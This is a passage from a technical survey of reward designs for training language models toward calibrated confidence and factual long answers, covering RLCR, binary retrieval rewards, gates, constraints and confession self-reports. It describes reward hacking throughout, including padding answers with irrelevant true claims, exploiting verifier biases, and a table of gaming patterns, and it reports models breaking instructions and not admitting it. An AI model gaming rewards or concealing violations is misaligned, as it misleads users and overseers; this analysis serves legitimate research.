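Some of the models trained with hackable rewards replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 instead of attempting an answer. On modified HotpotQA, the relative loss was greatest on hard questions, as the theory predicts. But the theory describes an incentive, and models don't always learn to follow it. The doubled penalty barely affected results on the hard BigMath problems, even though the model had only about a one-in-three chance of solving them. Perhaps the model kept answering because the dataset also contained many easier problems.

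A non-hackable reward can also produce a less accurate model. Equal weights lowered accuracy on DeepMath by 13 to 20 points, depending on difficulty, although Tan and colleagues describe the non-hackable rewards as largely similar in accuracy. RLCR stayed within about two points of correctness-only training on every dataset. On BigMath, its stated confidence was also well calibrated, while correctness-only training left the model overconfident. RLCR is therefore a reasonable default, though some other non-hackable rewards did about as well, and the full comparison covers only one small model.

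### RLCR on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, from which they had removed neither, one or both of the relevant passages. The model reasoned about the question, gave an answer, analysed its uncertainty and then stated a confidence. For comparison, they trained the same model with ordinary RLVR, and also trained a second model to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were correct. Calibration errors are in percentage points:

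| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| RLVR with second model | 63.0% | 7 | 53.9% | 24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

A model with 63% accuracy would have an error of 37 points if it claimed complete certainty every time. RLCR almost eliminated this overconfidence while lowering accuracy by less than one point. The reward reduced the error more than the written analysis did. Telling the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error only to 34 points, while the RLCR model had an error of 9 points without the analysis.

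Calibration carried over only partly to the other datasets. RLCR's calibration error there was less than half of RLVR's but seven times its error on HotpotQA. When the model answered the same question repeatedly, it sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers, so its probabilities added up to more than 100%. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining error is often high.

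After training on maths, RLCR reduced the calibration error on maths problems from 26 to 10 points. The separate checker did equally well and was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. RLCR's advantage over the checker is therefore clearer on HotpotQA than on maths, although RLCR doesn't require running two large models.

### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used the logarithmic score without a reward for correctness. This reward brought accuracy close to zero when Tan and colleagues trained answers and confidence together. In *Rewarding Doubt*, the model writes its answer first, and training treats that answer as fixed and updates only the confidence, so the model can't learn to improve its score by answering badly.

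The model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Since the logarithm of 0 is undefined, the researchers clip the extreme values slightly. A wrong answer scores $\ln 0.01 = -4.6$ at 99% confidence and −0.9 at 60%, so the reward heavily penalizes false certainty.

*Rewarding Doubt* trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA using PPO. The model's calibration error fell from 34.6 to 2.3 points, while its accuracy stayed at 63.1%. A small classifier that read the model's internal state had a lower calibration error, 1.9 points, but was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, was 0.82, compared with 0.86 for *Rewarding Doubt*. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

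Both measures are necessary because a model that answers 63% of questions correctly would have no calibration error if it stated 63% confidence in every answer, like a forecaster who always gives the yearly average chance of rain.

The results on new subjects were mixed. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the calibration error fell from 44.8 to 11.5 points. On CommonsenseQA it rose slightly, from 28.2 to 29.3, although the AUROC improved from 0.54 to 0.64. Accuracy on MedQA barely changed, going from 51% to about 52%, so a doctor using the model would have a better idea of when to distrust it but would get hardly any more correct answers.

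Because the reward depends on the verifier's verdict, the model learns to state the chance that the verifier will accept its answer rather than the chance that the answer is correct. With the strict verifier from the earlier example, which accepts 70% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, the best confidence to state for an answer with a 90% chance of being correct is $0.05 + 0.9 \times 0.65$, or about 64%.

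### Confidence within a long answer

A single confidence score, like a single verdict, would be too coarse for a whole biography. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to add a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A verifier uses retrieved evidence to rate the sentence's accuracy, and a logarithmic reward measures how well the model's score matches that rating. The confidence reward doesn't penalise a sentence for being false, so the model can leave a false sentence in the answer if it gives that sentence a low score.

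In one test, Llama 3 8B scored the sentences of fixed biographies. After training with GRPO, the rank correlation between its scores and the verifier's ratings rose from 0.01 to 0.65, and the calibration error fell from 24.1 to 4.2 points. LUQ, a method that compares several sampled answers, reached a correlation of 0.64. Zhang and colleagues report that their method was 20 times faster than LUQ when the model wrote its own answers, because it needs only one answer.

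People more often express doubt in words. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) call a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets readers make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

They began training Llama 2 7B with several answers to the same request. Another language model summarised these in one paragraph, stating its confidence in each claim according to how often the claim appeared. If 90% of the answers named one band and 5% another, the summary would express strong confidence in the first and mention the second as a possibility. They fine-tuned Llama on these summaries, then trained it with reinforcement learning. A simulated reader used each new paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a question, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the true answer.

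With this logarithmic reward, the model can't gain by stating something false and expressing doubt about it, because the reader would still not know the truth. If the paragraph leads the reader to assign the true answer a probability of 60%, the reward is −0.5, compared with −3.0 for a probability of 5%.

Both human and simulated readers made much better calibrated forecasts with the trained model than with a version trained only for correctness, with similar or better accuracy. The improvement carried over to science questions and biographies. The trained model's calibration was comparable to GPT-4's, although GPT-4 got far more facts right. Part of the accuracy gain on biographies may have come from vagueness, since Band and colleagues found that their models made more correct but less precise claims.

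A model's wording can also match its internal confidence without matching the facts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) call the match between wording and internal confidence "faithful calibration", and estimate internal confidence from how consistent the model's sampled answers are. A model that always gives the same wrong birthday and sounds certain is faithfully calibrated, but it still misleads the reader. Their reward therefore also includes correctness and ordinary calibration.

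Liu and colleagues first train a model to give each sentence a numerical confidence. The model also predicts what share of these numbers match its internal confidence, and good responses receive more weight in training if this prediction is accurate. Another language model then replaces the numbers with suitable phrases. Developers can change the style for a different audience without repeating the reinforcement learning. In human evaluations of qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness, the rewritten text won 96% of comparisons with the strongest alternative, but these comparisons don't show whether readers interpret the phrases correctly.

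A word like "probably" can convey a range of confidence levels. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) represents each hedging phrase as a distribution of perceived confidence, then rewrites answers using phrases that fit the intended level. The distributions come from a group of language models, so they may differ from how human readers interpret the phrases.

### Acting on a stated probability

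He and colleagues point out that methods of this kind often need an external rule to determine, from the stated probability, whether the user should see the answer. An application can set a confidence threshold based on how serious its errors would be, then show answers with $c$ above it and withhold the rest, as in Che and colleagues' method.

This separation lets developers use one trained model in many applications and change the threshold without further training. But the rule is only as reliable as the probabilities. If answers marked 95% are right only 75% of the time in a new domain, they will pass a 90% threshold and a quarter of them will be wrong. Developers therefore need some checked answers from the new domain to test, and possibly correct, the calibration before they rely on a threshold there.

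## Rewards for the facts in long answers

The verifier can give a short factual answer a single verdict of right, wrong or abstention. It has to check a biography claim by claim, because a biography has no single reference answer. An obvious reward is then factual precision, but a model can raise its precision by leaving things out, as in the two-fact biography of Elsa Varn. Suppose a model assigns 99% probability to a botanist's profession and 60% to the title of her book. Its expected precision is 0.99 if it states only the profession and about 0.80 if it states both.

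Models trained to reason before answering have particular trouble getting facts right in long answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tested two of them on six sets of open-ended questions. VeriScore found support for 44.7% of DeepSeek-R1's claims on average, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason first. QwQ 32B scored 38.3% and its non-reasoning counterpart, Qwen2.5 32B, scored 51.4%. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning aimed at maths and code doesn't train models to be factually accurate, but they didn't test this directly.

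### Precision, detail and relevance

Their own reward adds two terms to precision:

$$R = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{better than the reference response}]$$

$T$ is the number of claims in the answer, $S$ is the number that VeriScore marks as supported, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are weights. The last term is $\mu$ if a judge prefers the answer to a reference response and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

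The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. The added 1 also gives longer answers a slightly higher score for the same precision. At 80% precision, an answer with four supported claims out of five scores 4/6, or 0.67, while one with 16 out of 20 scores 16/21, or 0.76.

The second term is meant to stop the model from giving only a few safe facts. Because of the logarithm, each further supported claim adds less to the reward than the one before. The fifth adds $0.18\lambda$ and the seventeenth adds $0.06\lambda$.

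Neither term prevents the model from adding true claims that nobody asked for. Ten such claims would raise the first answer's score from 0.67 to 14/16, or 0.88, above the score of the longer answer that kept to the subject. Something similar happened in an early experiment. Asked who Leon Wildes was, the model answered that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

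The third term is meant to prevent this. The starting model, Llama 3.1 8B, writes its own response to the question and then judges whether the new answer is better than that response. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0.1, which looks too low for the short example, where padding gains 0.21, but padding gains less in a long answer. After training, an average answer had 29.0 supported claims and 10.8 unsupported ones. Adding ten irrelevant true claims to it would raise its precision term by only 0.06, and it would take 22 to gain more than the 0.1 that the third term can add.

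### What each term did in training

The researchers first fine-tuned Llama on about 3,000 synthetic questions, using the most precise of ten sampled answers to each as the target. They then trained it with GRPO on another 4,000. These are averages over the six test sets, with GPT-4o judging which answer was more helpful:

| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Wins against starting model |
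|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

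The version without the detail term produced the paper's main result, a gain of 23.1 points in precision with 23% more supported claims, and was also the most helpful. With a small weight on detail, the model stated 13% more supported facts but lost one point of precision, so Chen, Kulikov and colleagues consider both versions reasonable.

Supervised fine-tuning made the answers less detailed, reducing the average number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5. Reinforcement learning that rewarded precision alone then raised it to 30.0, perhaps partly because the reward's first term slightly favours longer answers. The model exploited this reward by adding less relevant facts. When the reward also included detail but not relevance, precision and detail both improved further, but the answers became less helpful.

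Padding returned when the weight on detail rose to 0.1. At that weight, 13 irrelevant claims are enough to outweigh the relevance term in the average answer above, down from 22 at the lower weight.

Training with DPO on pairs ranked by precision reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but won only 37.8% of comparisons. GRPO with a reward for precision alone won 43.5%, so the relevance term accounts for most of GRPO's advantage in helpfulness. Training on newly generated answers may account for the rest.

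About three in ten claims still had no support after training. VeriScore supplied both the reward and the final measurement, although it used different language models for the two, and no people checked the results.

### Credit only for an answer without errors

Chen, Asai and colleagues use a simpler reward. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward is 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between the whole response and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. An abstention also gets a reward of 1.

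They argue that an all-or-nothing score is harder to game because it gives no partial credit. Adding ten true claims doesn't raise the score of an answer that contains an error or one that already scores 1. A change of style that would move a graded score from 0.70 to 0.71 usually has no effect either.

The formula for the optimal RLHF model supports this argument. In it, a reward of $r$ multiplies a response's initial probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 0.001, the value used for the larger of the two models, a 0.01 difference in graded reward between two answers changes their relative probability by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Small flaws in the scoring can therefore have large effects. A binary reward multiplies the probabilities of all passing answers by the same factor, so their relative probabilities don't change. The optimal model therefore behaves like the starting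 model with nearly all the failed answers removed.

The same formula shows when the model should abstain. The reward alone gives it no reason to answer, since abstaining always earns 1. But suppose the starting model abstains 5% of the time. If 90% of its answers to a question are correct, the optimal model abstains only about 6% of the time. That rises to 34% if 10% of the answers are correct, and to 84% if 1% are. A model that never abstained before training couldn't learn to abstain this way.

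Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and 4B with GRPO. The results for the 8B model were as follows, with the long answers tested on biographies and other factual requests and the short ones on PopQA and GPQA:

| Training | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval score | Average of ten general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
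| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| GRPO with VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| GRPO with binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

On PopQA, the model trained with the binary reward abstained on 55.2% of questions, and the accuracy of the answers it did give rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When it had to guess, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had not forgotten the facts. (The paper's abstract reports "44.4%" fewer incorrect answers on PopQA. This is the fall in percentage points, from 71.2% to 26.8%, which is a relative reduction of 62%.)

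The evidence on general skills is less conclusive than the table suggests. The researchers stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, which helps to preserve those skills under any reward. They also describe the competing reward as VeriScore and don't mention a relevance term. Its low AlpacaEval score resembles what Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw when they left that term out of their reward, so this isn't a fair test of the complete version.

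A separate experiment gives better evidence for all-or-nothing scoring. When the same verifier gave a rating from 0 to 10 instead, the model learned to exploit the verifier's bias toward certain styles. But a binary score isn't sufficient by itself, since converting VeriScore to pass or fail at 50% also made the model less helpful.

### When one slip costs everything

One objection to an all-or-nothing reward is that an answer with 29 true claims and one error earns no more than an answer with 30 errors. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, a 30-claim answer passes 21% of the time and a five-claim answer 77%. At 80% per claim, these figures fall to 0.1% and 33%, so the reward would strongly favour short answers on difficult subjects. At that rate, all the answers would fail in 99% of GRPO groups of eight 30-claim answers, and the model would learn nothing from those groups.

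The biographies did become much shorter. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all of the claims removed were unsupported. The verifier used in training is also less strict than the objection assumes. It fails an answer only when it finds a contradiction, so an answer with several unsupported claims can still pass.

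This leniency could also let the model raise its reward by inventing details about obscure people. However, the evaluation counted unsupported claims as errors, and the average number of errors per biography fell from 21.2 to 5.0, so the model doesn't seem to have learned to do this. The remaining five errors are still more than a third of its claims.

The objection is stronger when the KL penalty is weak. In one set of runs with $\beta$ at 0.001, the model gave very short, uninformative answers and became less helpful. Raising $\beta$ to 0.003 prevented this. The 8B model in the table did not become less helpful at the lower value, so the right setting probably depends on the model, and developers have to find it by experiment.

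### Rewarding facts the model already knows

Knowledge-level consistency training, by Li, Wang and colleagues, gives explicit credit for detail. It uses the checklist and truthfulness model described earlier, so training needs no searches. The checklist holds about 11 facts per question. The main part of the reward is

$$R = w_1\,\frac{C}{C+X+M} + w_2\,\frac{C}{C+X} + w_3\,\bar s$$

where $C$ is the number of checklist facts that the answer states correctly, $X$ the number it contradicts and $M$ the number it omits. $\bar s$ is the truthfulness model's average score for all the claims in the answer. The weights add up to 1. Smaller terms reward general quality and the right format, and a penalty discourages answers longer than 850 tokens.

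For Elsa Varn, the imaginary botanist, the checklist would contain her four documented facts. Suppose the truthfulness model scores each of these at 0.9, the claim about her bees at 0.6 and each false claim at 0.3. With weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, the earlier biographies score as follows:

| Answer | Content | Factual precision | Consistency reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Four documented facts, the bees and the false prize | 0.67 | 0.88 |
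| B | Four documented facts and the bees | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| C | Four documented facts and four false claims | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| D | Her profession and birth year | 1.00 | 0.83 |

D no longer comes first, because it omits half the checklist. The penalty for mentioning the bees is also small. Without them, B would score 0.95.

Li, Wang and colleagues varied the weights when training the pretrained Qwen2.5 14B. The table gives precision and recall on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, where 32 supported claims earn full recall. The last column gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won on Factory, the set of difficult questions mentioned earlier:

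| $w_1$ (coverage) | $w_2$ (checklist accuracy) | $w_3$ (truthfulness) | Recall | Precision | Wins against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | | 66.1% | 43.5% | |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 67.8% | 42.4% | 81.5% |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 69.5% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 68.1% | 55.2% | 65.5% |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 43.4% | 67.9% | 22.9% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 36.9% | 72.4% | 15.3% |

These results show a trade-off between precision and detail. Rewarding truthfulness alone gave the highest precision, but the model left out much of what it knew and its answers lost most comparisons. With the checklist alone, the model covered more facts but was slightly less precise than before training. The researchers chose weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, which improved both precision and detail. A developer who cares more about errors could reasonably choose different weights.

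The method also compared well with using FActScore as the reward, which raised LongWiki precision to 47.3% but reduced recall to 53.2%. When training started from a model already fine-tuned to reason, the FActScore reward gave a slightly higher FActScore (57.6% against 55.7%) but much lower LongWiki recall (47.2% against 66.3%). The high win rates are less informative because the opponent was a pretrained model given only ten examples of how to answer.

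The reward depends on the truthfulness model, which was right about 83% of the time on a test with equal numbers of true and false claims. The language model could therefore learn to state falsehoods that the truthfulness model tends to rate as true. True but irrelevant remarks also raise $\bar s$, although the length penalty limits how many the language model can add.

### Separating reasoning from the final answer

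All these rewards score the final answer. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, instead teach a model to judge its reasoning before deciding what to include in the answer. Their method, calibration-aware generation, uses supervised fine-tuning. For smaller models, it also uses distillation, in which a larger model guides the smaller one on text that the smaller one has written.

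To prepare the training data, the researchers let a model reason and answer as usual. They label each step of the reasoning as reliable if VeriScore finds support for a large enough share of its claims. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer to remove or soften whatever depends on unreliable steps, without adding anything new. Fine-tuning on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer teaches the model to produce both by itself. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised average precision from 67.8% to 79.8%.

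Like the confidence threshold for short answers, the cut-off for a reliable step balances the gain from including a true step against the loss from including a false one. But the model applies this cut-off to each part of an answer, so it can leave out an unreliable part without abstaining from the whole question.

The labels affect what the model writes. When Luo and colleagues changed unreliable labels to reliable ones, the answers became longer, and the opposite change made them shorter.

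They also retrained their models with the two reinforcement learning rewards described above. These are averages over five sets of questions, with GPT-5 running VeriScore. The last column for each model is the F1 score, averaged over the answers:

| Training | Qwen3 8B, precision | Qwen3 8B, recall | Qwen3 8B, F1 | Llama 3.1 8B, precision | Llama 3.1 8B, recall | Llama 3.1 8B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
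| None | 60.2% | 79.4% | 65.6% | 62.9% | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| Precision, detail and relevance | 60.3% | 78.0% | 65.2% | 63.0% | 80.6% | 68.0% |
| Binary reward | 62.7% | 76.2% | 65.8% | 62.6% | 81.0% | 68.1% |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | 70.8% | 73.1% | 69.1% | 70.4% | 79.0% | 71.8% |
| The same with distillation | 69.7% | 76.8% | 70.6% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Calibration-aware generation gave the highest precision and the best F1 for both models. It lowered recall somewhat on Qwen3 8B, though distillation recovered part of the loss. These figures may not capture all the lost detail, because Qwen3 8B's answers became 63% shorter and recall stops rising once an answer contains a typical number of supported claims. Removing facts beyond that number therefore does not lower recall.

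The comparison is weak evidence against the other two rewards, because the reruns hardly reproduced their published gains. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reported that precision rose by 23.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B, but it rose by only 0.1 in the rerun. Supervised fine-tuning before their reinforcement learning accounted for 10.9 of the 23.1 points, which may explain some of the gap. For the binary reward, the original experiment reduced unsupported claims in Qwen3 8B's biographies from 76.2% to 45.8%, but in the rerun, precision on biographies fell from 30.7% to 29.6%. Either the reruns used poor settings or the original gains depend heavily on the training data and verifier.

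### How to recognise gaming in the text

| Training signal | What it credits | How a model can game it | What the gaming looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision alone | A high share of supported claims | Leave out uncertain facts or add easy ones | "Elsa Varn was a botanist", or a list of truisms |
| Precision, detail and relevance | Supported claims, their number and a better answer than the reference | Add true claims that the relevance judge tolerates | A lawyer's biography that turns into an essay on immigration law |
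| Binary retrieval-augmented reward | An answer that no retrieved document contradicts | Say very little, abstain too often or invent details that no document mentions | One vague sentence, or a confident story about an obscure person's childhood |
| Knowledge-level consistency | Coverage of known facts and a high truthfulness score | State falsehoods that the truthfulness model accepts, or add safe generalities | The expected facts mixed with plausible errors and filler |
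| Calibration-aware generation | Similarity to labelled reasoning and a filtered answer | No reward to maximise, but the model can copy labelling mistakes | A short, confident answer that repeats an error marked as reliable or omits a poorly documented fact |

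## Combining factual rewards with helpfulness

Training a model only for factual accuracy can make its answers short, dull or irrelevant. Developers also want answers to be useful and pleasant to read, and these aims can conflict. Suppose answer A is lively and complete but half of its claims are false, so it scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for facts. Answer B is drier and leaves more out, and it scores 0.6 and 0.9. With $h$ for the helpfulness score and $f$ for the factual score, the four main ways to combine them treat A and B as follows:

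| Method | Reward | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $(1-w)\,h + w f$ | B if $w$ is above 0.43, otherwise A |
| Gate | $h$ if $f$ is at least 0.8, otherwise 0 | B |
| Constraint | $h - \lambda\,(1-f)$, where training adjusts $\lambda$ to keep average error within a budget | B if $\lambda$ is above 0.75, otherwise A |
| Separate rewards | $f$ on factual prompts, $h$ on the rest | B on factual prompts, A on the rest |

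### The weighted sum and the cost of an error

When facts have weight $w$, A scores $0.9 - 0.4w$ and B scores $0.6 + 0.3w$. They tie when $w$ is 3/7, or about 0.43. Which one scores higher depends on the scales as well as the weight. If helpfulness is marked out of 10 and the marks aren't rescaled, A gets 9 for helpfulness and B gets 6, and B scores higher overall only if $w$ is above about 0.88.

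The weight also determines how much an error costs. Take the question about an obscure person's birthday. Suppose the judge of helpfulness can't check the date and gives any date 0.5 and "I don't know" 0. The verifier gives 1 for a right date or an abstention and 0 for a wrong date. If the model's best guess has a probability $q$ of being right, guessing earns $0.5(1-w) + wq$ on average and abstaining earns $w$. Guessing therefore pays if

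$$q > 1 - \frac{0.5\,(1-w)}{w}$$

This is a confidence threshold, so each weight corresponds to a penalty $L$ in the three-way reward for short answers:

| Weight on facts | Confidence threshold | Equivalent penalty $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.875 | 7 |

If the factual reward has a weight of a third or less, the model does best by always guessing. A developer who weights facts and helpfulness equally may not realise that a 51% chance of being right is then enough to justify a guess.

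Researchers usually choose the weight by experiment. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) tunes the coefficients of its task reward and hallucination penalty on a set of development questions. How heavily an error counts then depends on how the researchers score those questions. The balance can also change unintentionally when a developer adds another reward. If facts and helpfulness each have a weight of 0.5 and the developer adds user ratings with the same weight, facts fall from half of the total to a third. OpenAI believed that new signals had similarly weakened its main reward in the GPT-4o update it withdrew.

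A sum also lets gains in one quality hide losses in another. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a medical model that researchers trained only on the outcome of its reasoning and then graded on five qualities. Correctness, relevance and consistency improved by 0.60, 0.30 and 0.78 points, while factual support fell by 0.43 and the score for overclaiming worsened by 0.10. The combined score still rose from 3.42 to 3.65. When the reward included faithfulness to the evidence, factual support reached 4.55 and correctness hardly changed (4.35 against 4.38).

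### A gate for style

A gate gives no credit for helpfulness or style until a response passes the factual check. If the gate requires a factual score of at least 0.8, A earns nothing, however well written it is. But the gate depends on the verifier's accuracy. Suppose B contains ten claims, nine of them true, and the verifier rejects each true claim 10% of the time and always rejects the false one. B then passes only about 77% of the time. When it fails, A and B both earn 0, and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

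Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, keep a training signal below the gate. They trained a judge model to mark any text that a supplied document doesn't support, and used this reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + r_{\text{writing}} & \text{if the judge marks nothing} \\ -u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $u$ is the share of the response that the judge marks, and $r_{\text{writing}}$ comes from comparing the response with a reference answer. The reward is −0.5 when the judge marks half of the response and −0.1 when it marks a tenth, so the model can improve before any of its responses pass.

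They trained Qwen3 4B on summaries, questions and creative writing. Creative prompts made up 95% of the data at first and 5% at the end. The first two columns give the share of responses that the judge marked as containing unsupported text, and the others give scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers:

| Reward | Summaries | Question answering | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
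|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.3% | 3.3% | 17.0 | 11.2 |
| Facts only | 0.7% | 1.0% | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Writing only | 24.3% | 2.7% | 43.4 | 11.5 |
| Equal-weight sum | 3.7% | 0.9% | 28.8 | 5.6 |
| Gate | 1.1% | 1.0% | 27.5 | 12.4 |

Training for facts alone roughly halved both Arena-Hard scores, and training for writing alone more than tripled the share of faulty summaries. Summaries grew steadily longer with the writing reward and quickly got shorter with the factual reward. With the gate, their length increased at first and then levelled off.

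The gate's own contribution is less clear. When Yu and colleagues kept the gate but mixed the prompts in fixed proportions, the judge marked 4.1% of summaries and creative writing scored 23.7, both worse than with the equal-weight sum. When training moved from factual prompts to creative ones, the figures were 9.6% and 34.3. The order of the training data therefore had a large effect, and it may partly explain how the gate compared with the sum.

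The judge also supplied both the reward and the final measurement. It caught only 61% of the human-annotated summaries that contained unsupported text, so the model could have learned to make errors that the judge misses. Yu and colleagues ran each experiment once.

Other designs make the gate gradual. *Features as Rewards* multiplies scores for legibility, relevance and truth, so a low score on any of them reduces the whole reward. Multiplying the two scores in the worked example gives 0.45 for A and 0.54 for B. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, scales the factual penalty by a smooth function of the task reward. Its developers also weighted the claims in that penalty, because the model could otherwise lower its share of false claims by padding its answers with trivial true ones.

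### A constraint with an adjustable multiplier

Instead of choosing a weight, a developer can choose an acceptable level of error and let training find the weight. The aim is then to maximise average helpfulness while keeping the average of $1-f$ at or below a budget $\delta$. The model trains on the reward $h - \lambda(1-f)$, and the multiplier $\lambda$ changes after each update:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\text{average error} - \delta)\big)$$

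where $\eta$ sets the size of the change. Suppose the budget is 0.2, $\eta$ is 0.5, and the model starts by always writing A. Its error is 0.5, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.15 per update and reaches 0.90 after six. B becomes the better answer once $\lambda$ passes 0.75, which is equivalent to a weight of 0.43 in the sum. If the model switches to B, its error falls to 0.1 and $\lambda$ starts to fall again.

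Unlike a gate, which applies to each answer, the budget applies only to the average. A model can therefore meet a budget of 0.2 while writing A a quarter of the time, because $0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.2$. That might be acceptable for trivia but hardly for medical advice.

In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) applied a constraint to models that read images as well as text. They balanced overall correctness against errors that people tend to miss. For example, most people would notice if a model described a cloudy sky as clear, but they might not notice if it wrongly called a boat wooden. The reward did not include helpfulness.

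To measure this difficulty, five volunteers judged each claim against its image, with a limit of 20 seconds. If a share $a$ of them judged it correctly, a model's error on that question has a weight of $1-a$. The reward is

$$R = C - \frac{\lambda}{p}\,(1-a)\,(1-C)$$

where $C$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and $p$ is the share of training questions with human judgements. A wrong response costs four times as much in penalty when one volunteer in five judged the claim correctly as when four did.

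The researchers used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which the responses are all correct or all wrong. They measured the error before discarding these groups, because the remaining ones exclude the questions that the model always gets wrong. They also stopped dividing by the standard deviation, because doing so would have cancelled the penalty, as it did in the training with stated thresholds.

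The table gives accuracy on all questions and on those with errors that people find hard to spot:

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL 3B, all | Qwen2.5-VL 3B, hard to spot | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, all | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, hard to spot | LLaVA-OneVision 8B, all | LLaVA-OneVision 8B, hard to spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 70.0% | 44.5% | 77.8% | 58.9% | 77.3% | 56.8% |
| Fixed $\lambda$ of 0.5 | 72.3% | 47.1% | 78.8% | 60.7% | 77.4% | 57.0% |
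| Fixed $\lambda$ of 1 | 73.6% | 50.7% | 77.5% | 59.6% | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Adjustable $\lambda$ | 72.8% | 54.2% | 78.3% | 64.7% | 79.0% | 65.1% |

The adjustable multiplier was always best on the hard-to-spot questions, though a fixed one gave slightly higher overall accuracy on both Qwen models. Scores on two general benchmarks were no lower than after training for correctness alone. A budget of 0.1 worked best on the validation data, but the weighted error on the test questions still exceeded it, at 0.11 to 0.15.

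Pang and colleagues also asked ten people to check false sentences from LLaVA's image descriptions, 100 for each version of the model. The participants detected 70% of the errors from the original model, 60% after training for correctness alone and 77% after training with the constraint. The fall to 60% suggests that even a reward for correct answers can leave errors that people find harder to notice, although the sample is small.

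### Separate rewards and confessions

The fourth option is to use separate rewards, which avoids trading one quality against another within a single score. A developer can use different rewards for different kinds of prompt, as FLAME does, or for different parts of the output. In the second case, the developer rewards the answer $y$ with $R_{\text{answer}}(x, y)$ and an additional report $z$ with $R_{\text{report}}(x, y, z)$, and never adds the two rewards together.

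OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a self-report called a "confession". After answering, the model is prompted to list the instructions and objectives the answer should have met, assess whether it met them, and note any uncertainty. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a violation.

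OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke instructions and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. If this is a share of all responses, the model failed to admit a higher share of its violations. For example, if it broke instructions in 40% of responses, it failed to admit 11% of those violations.

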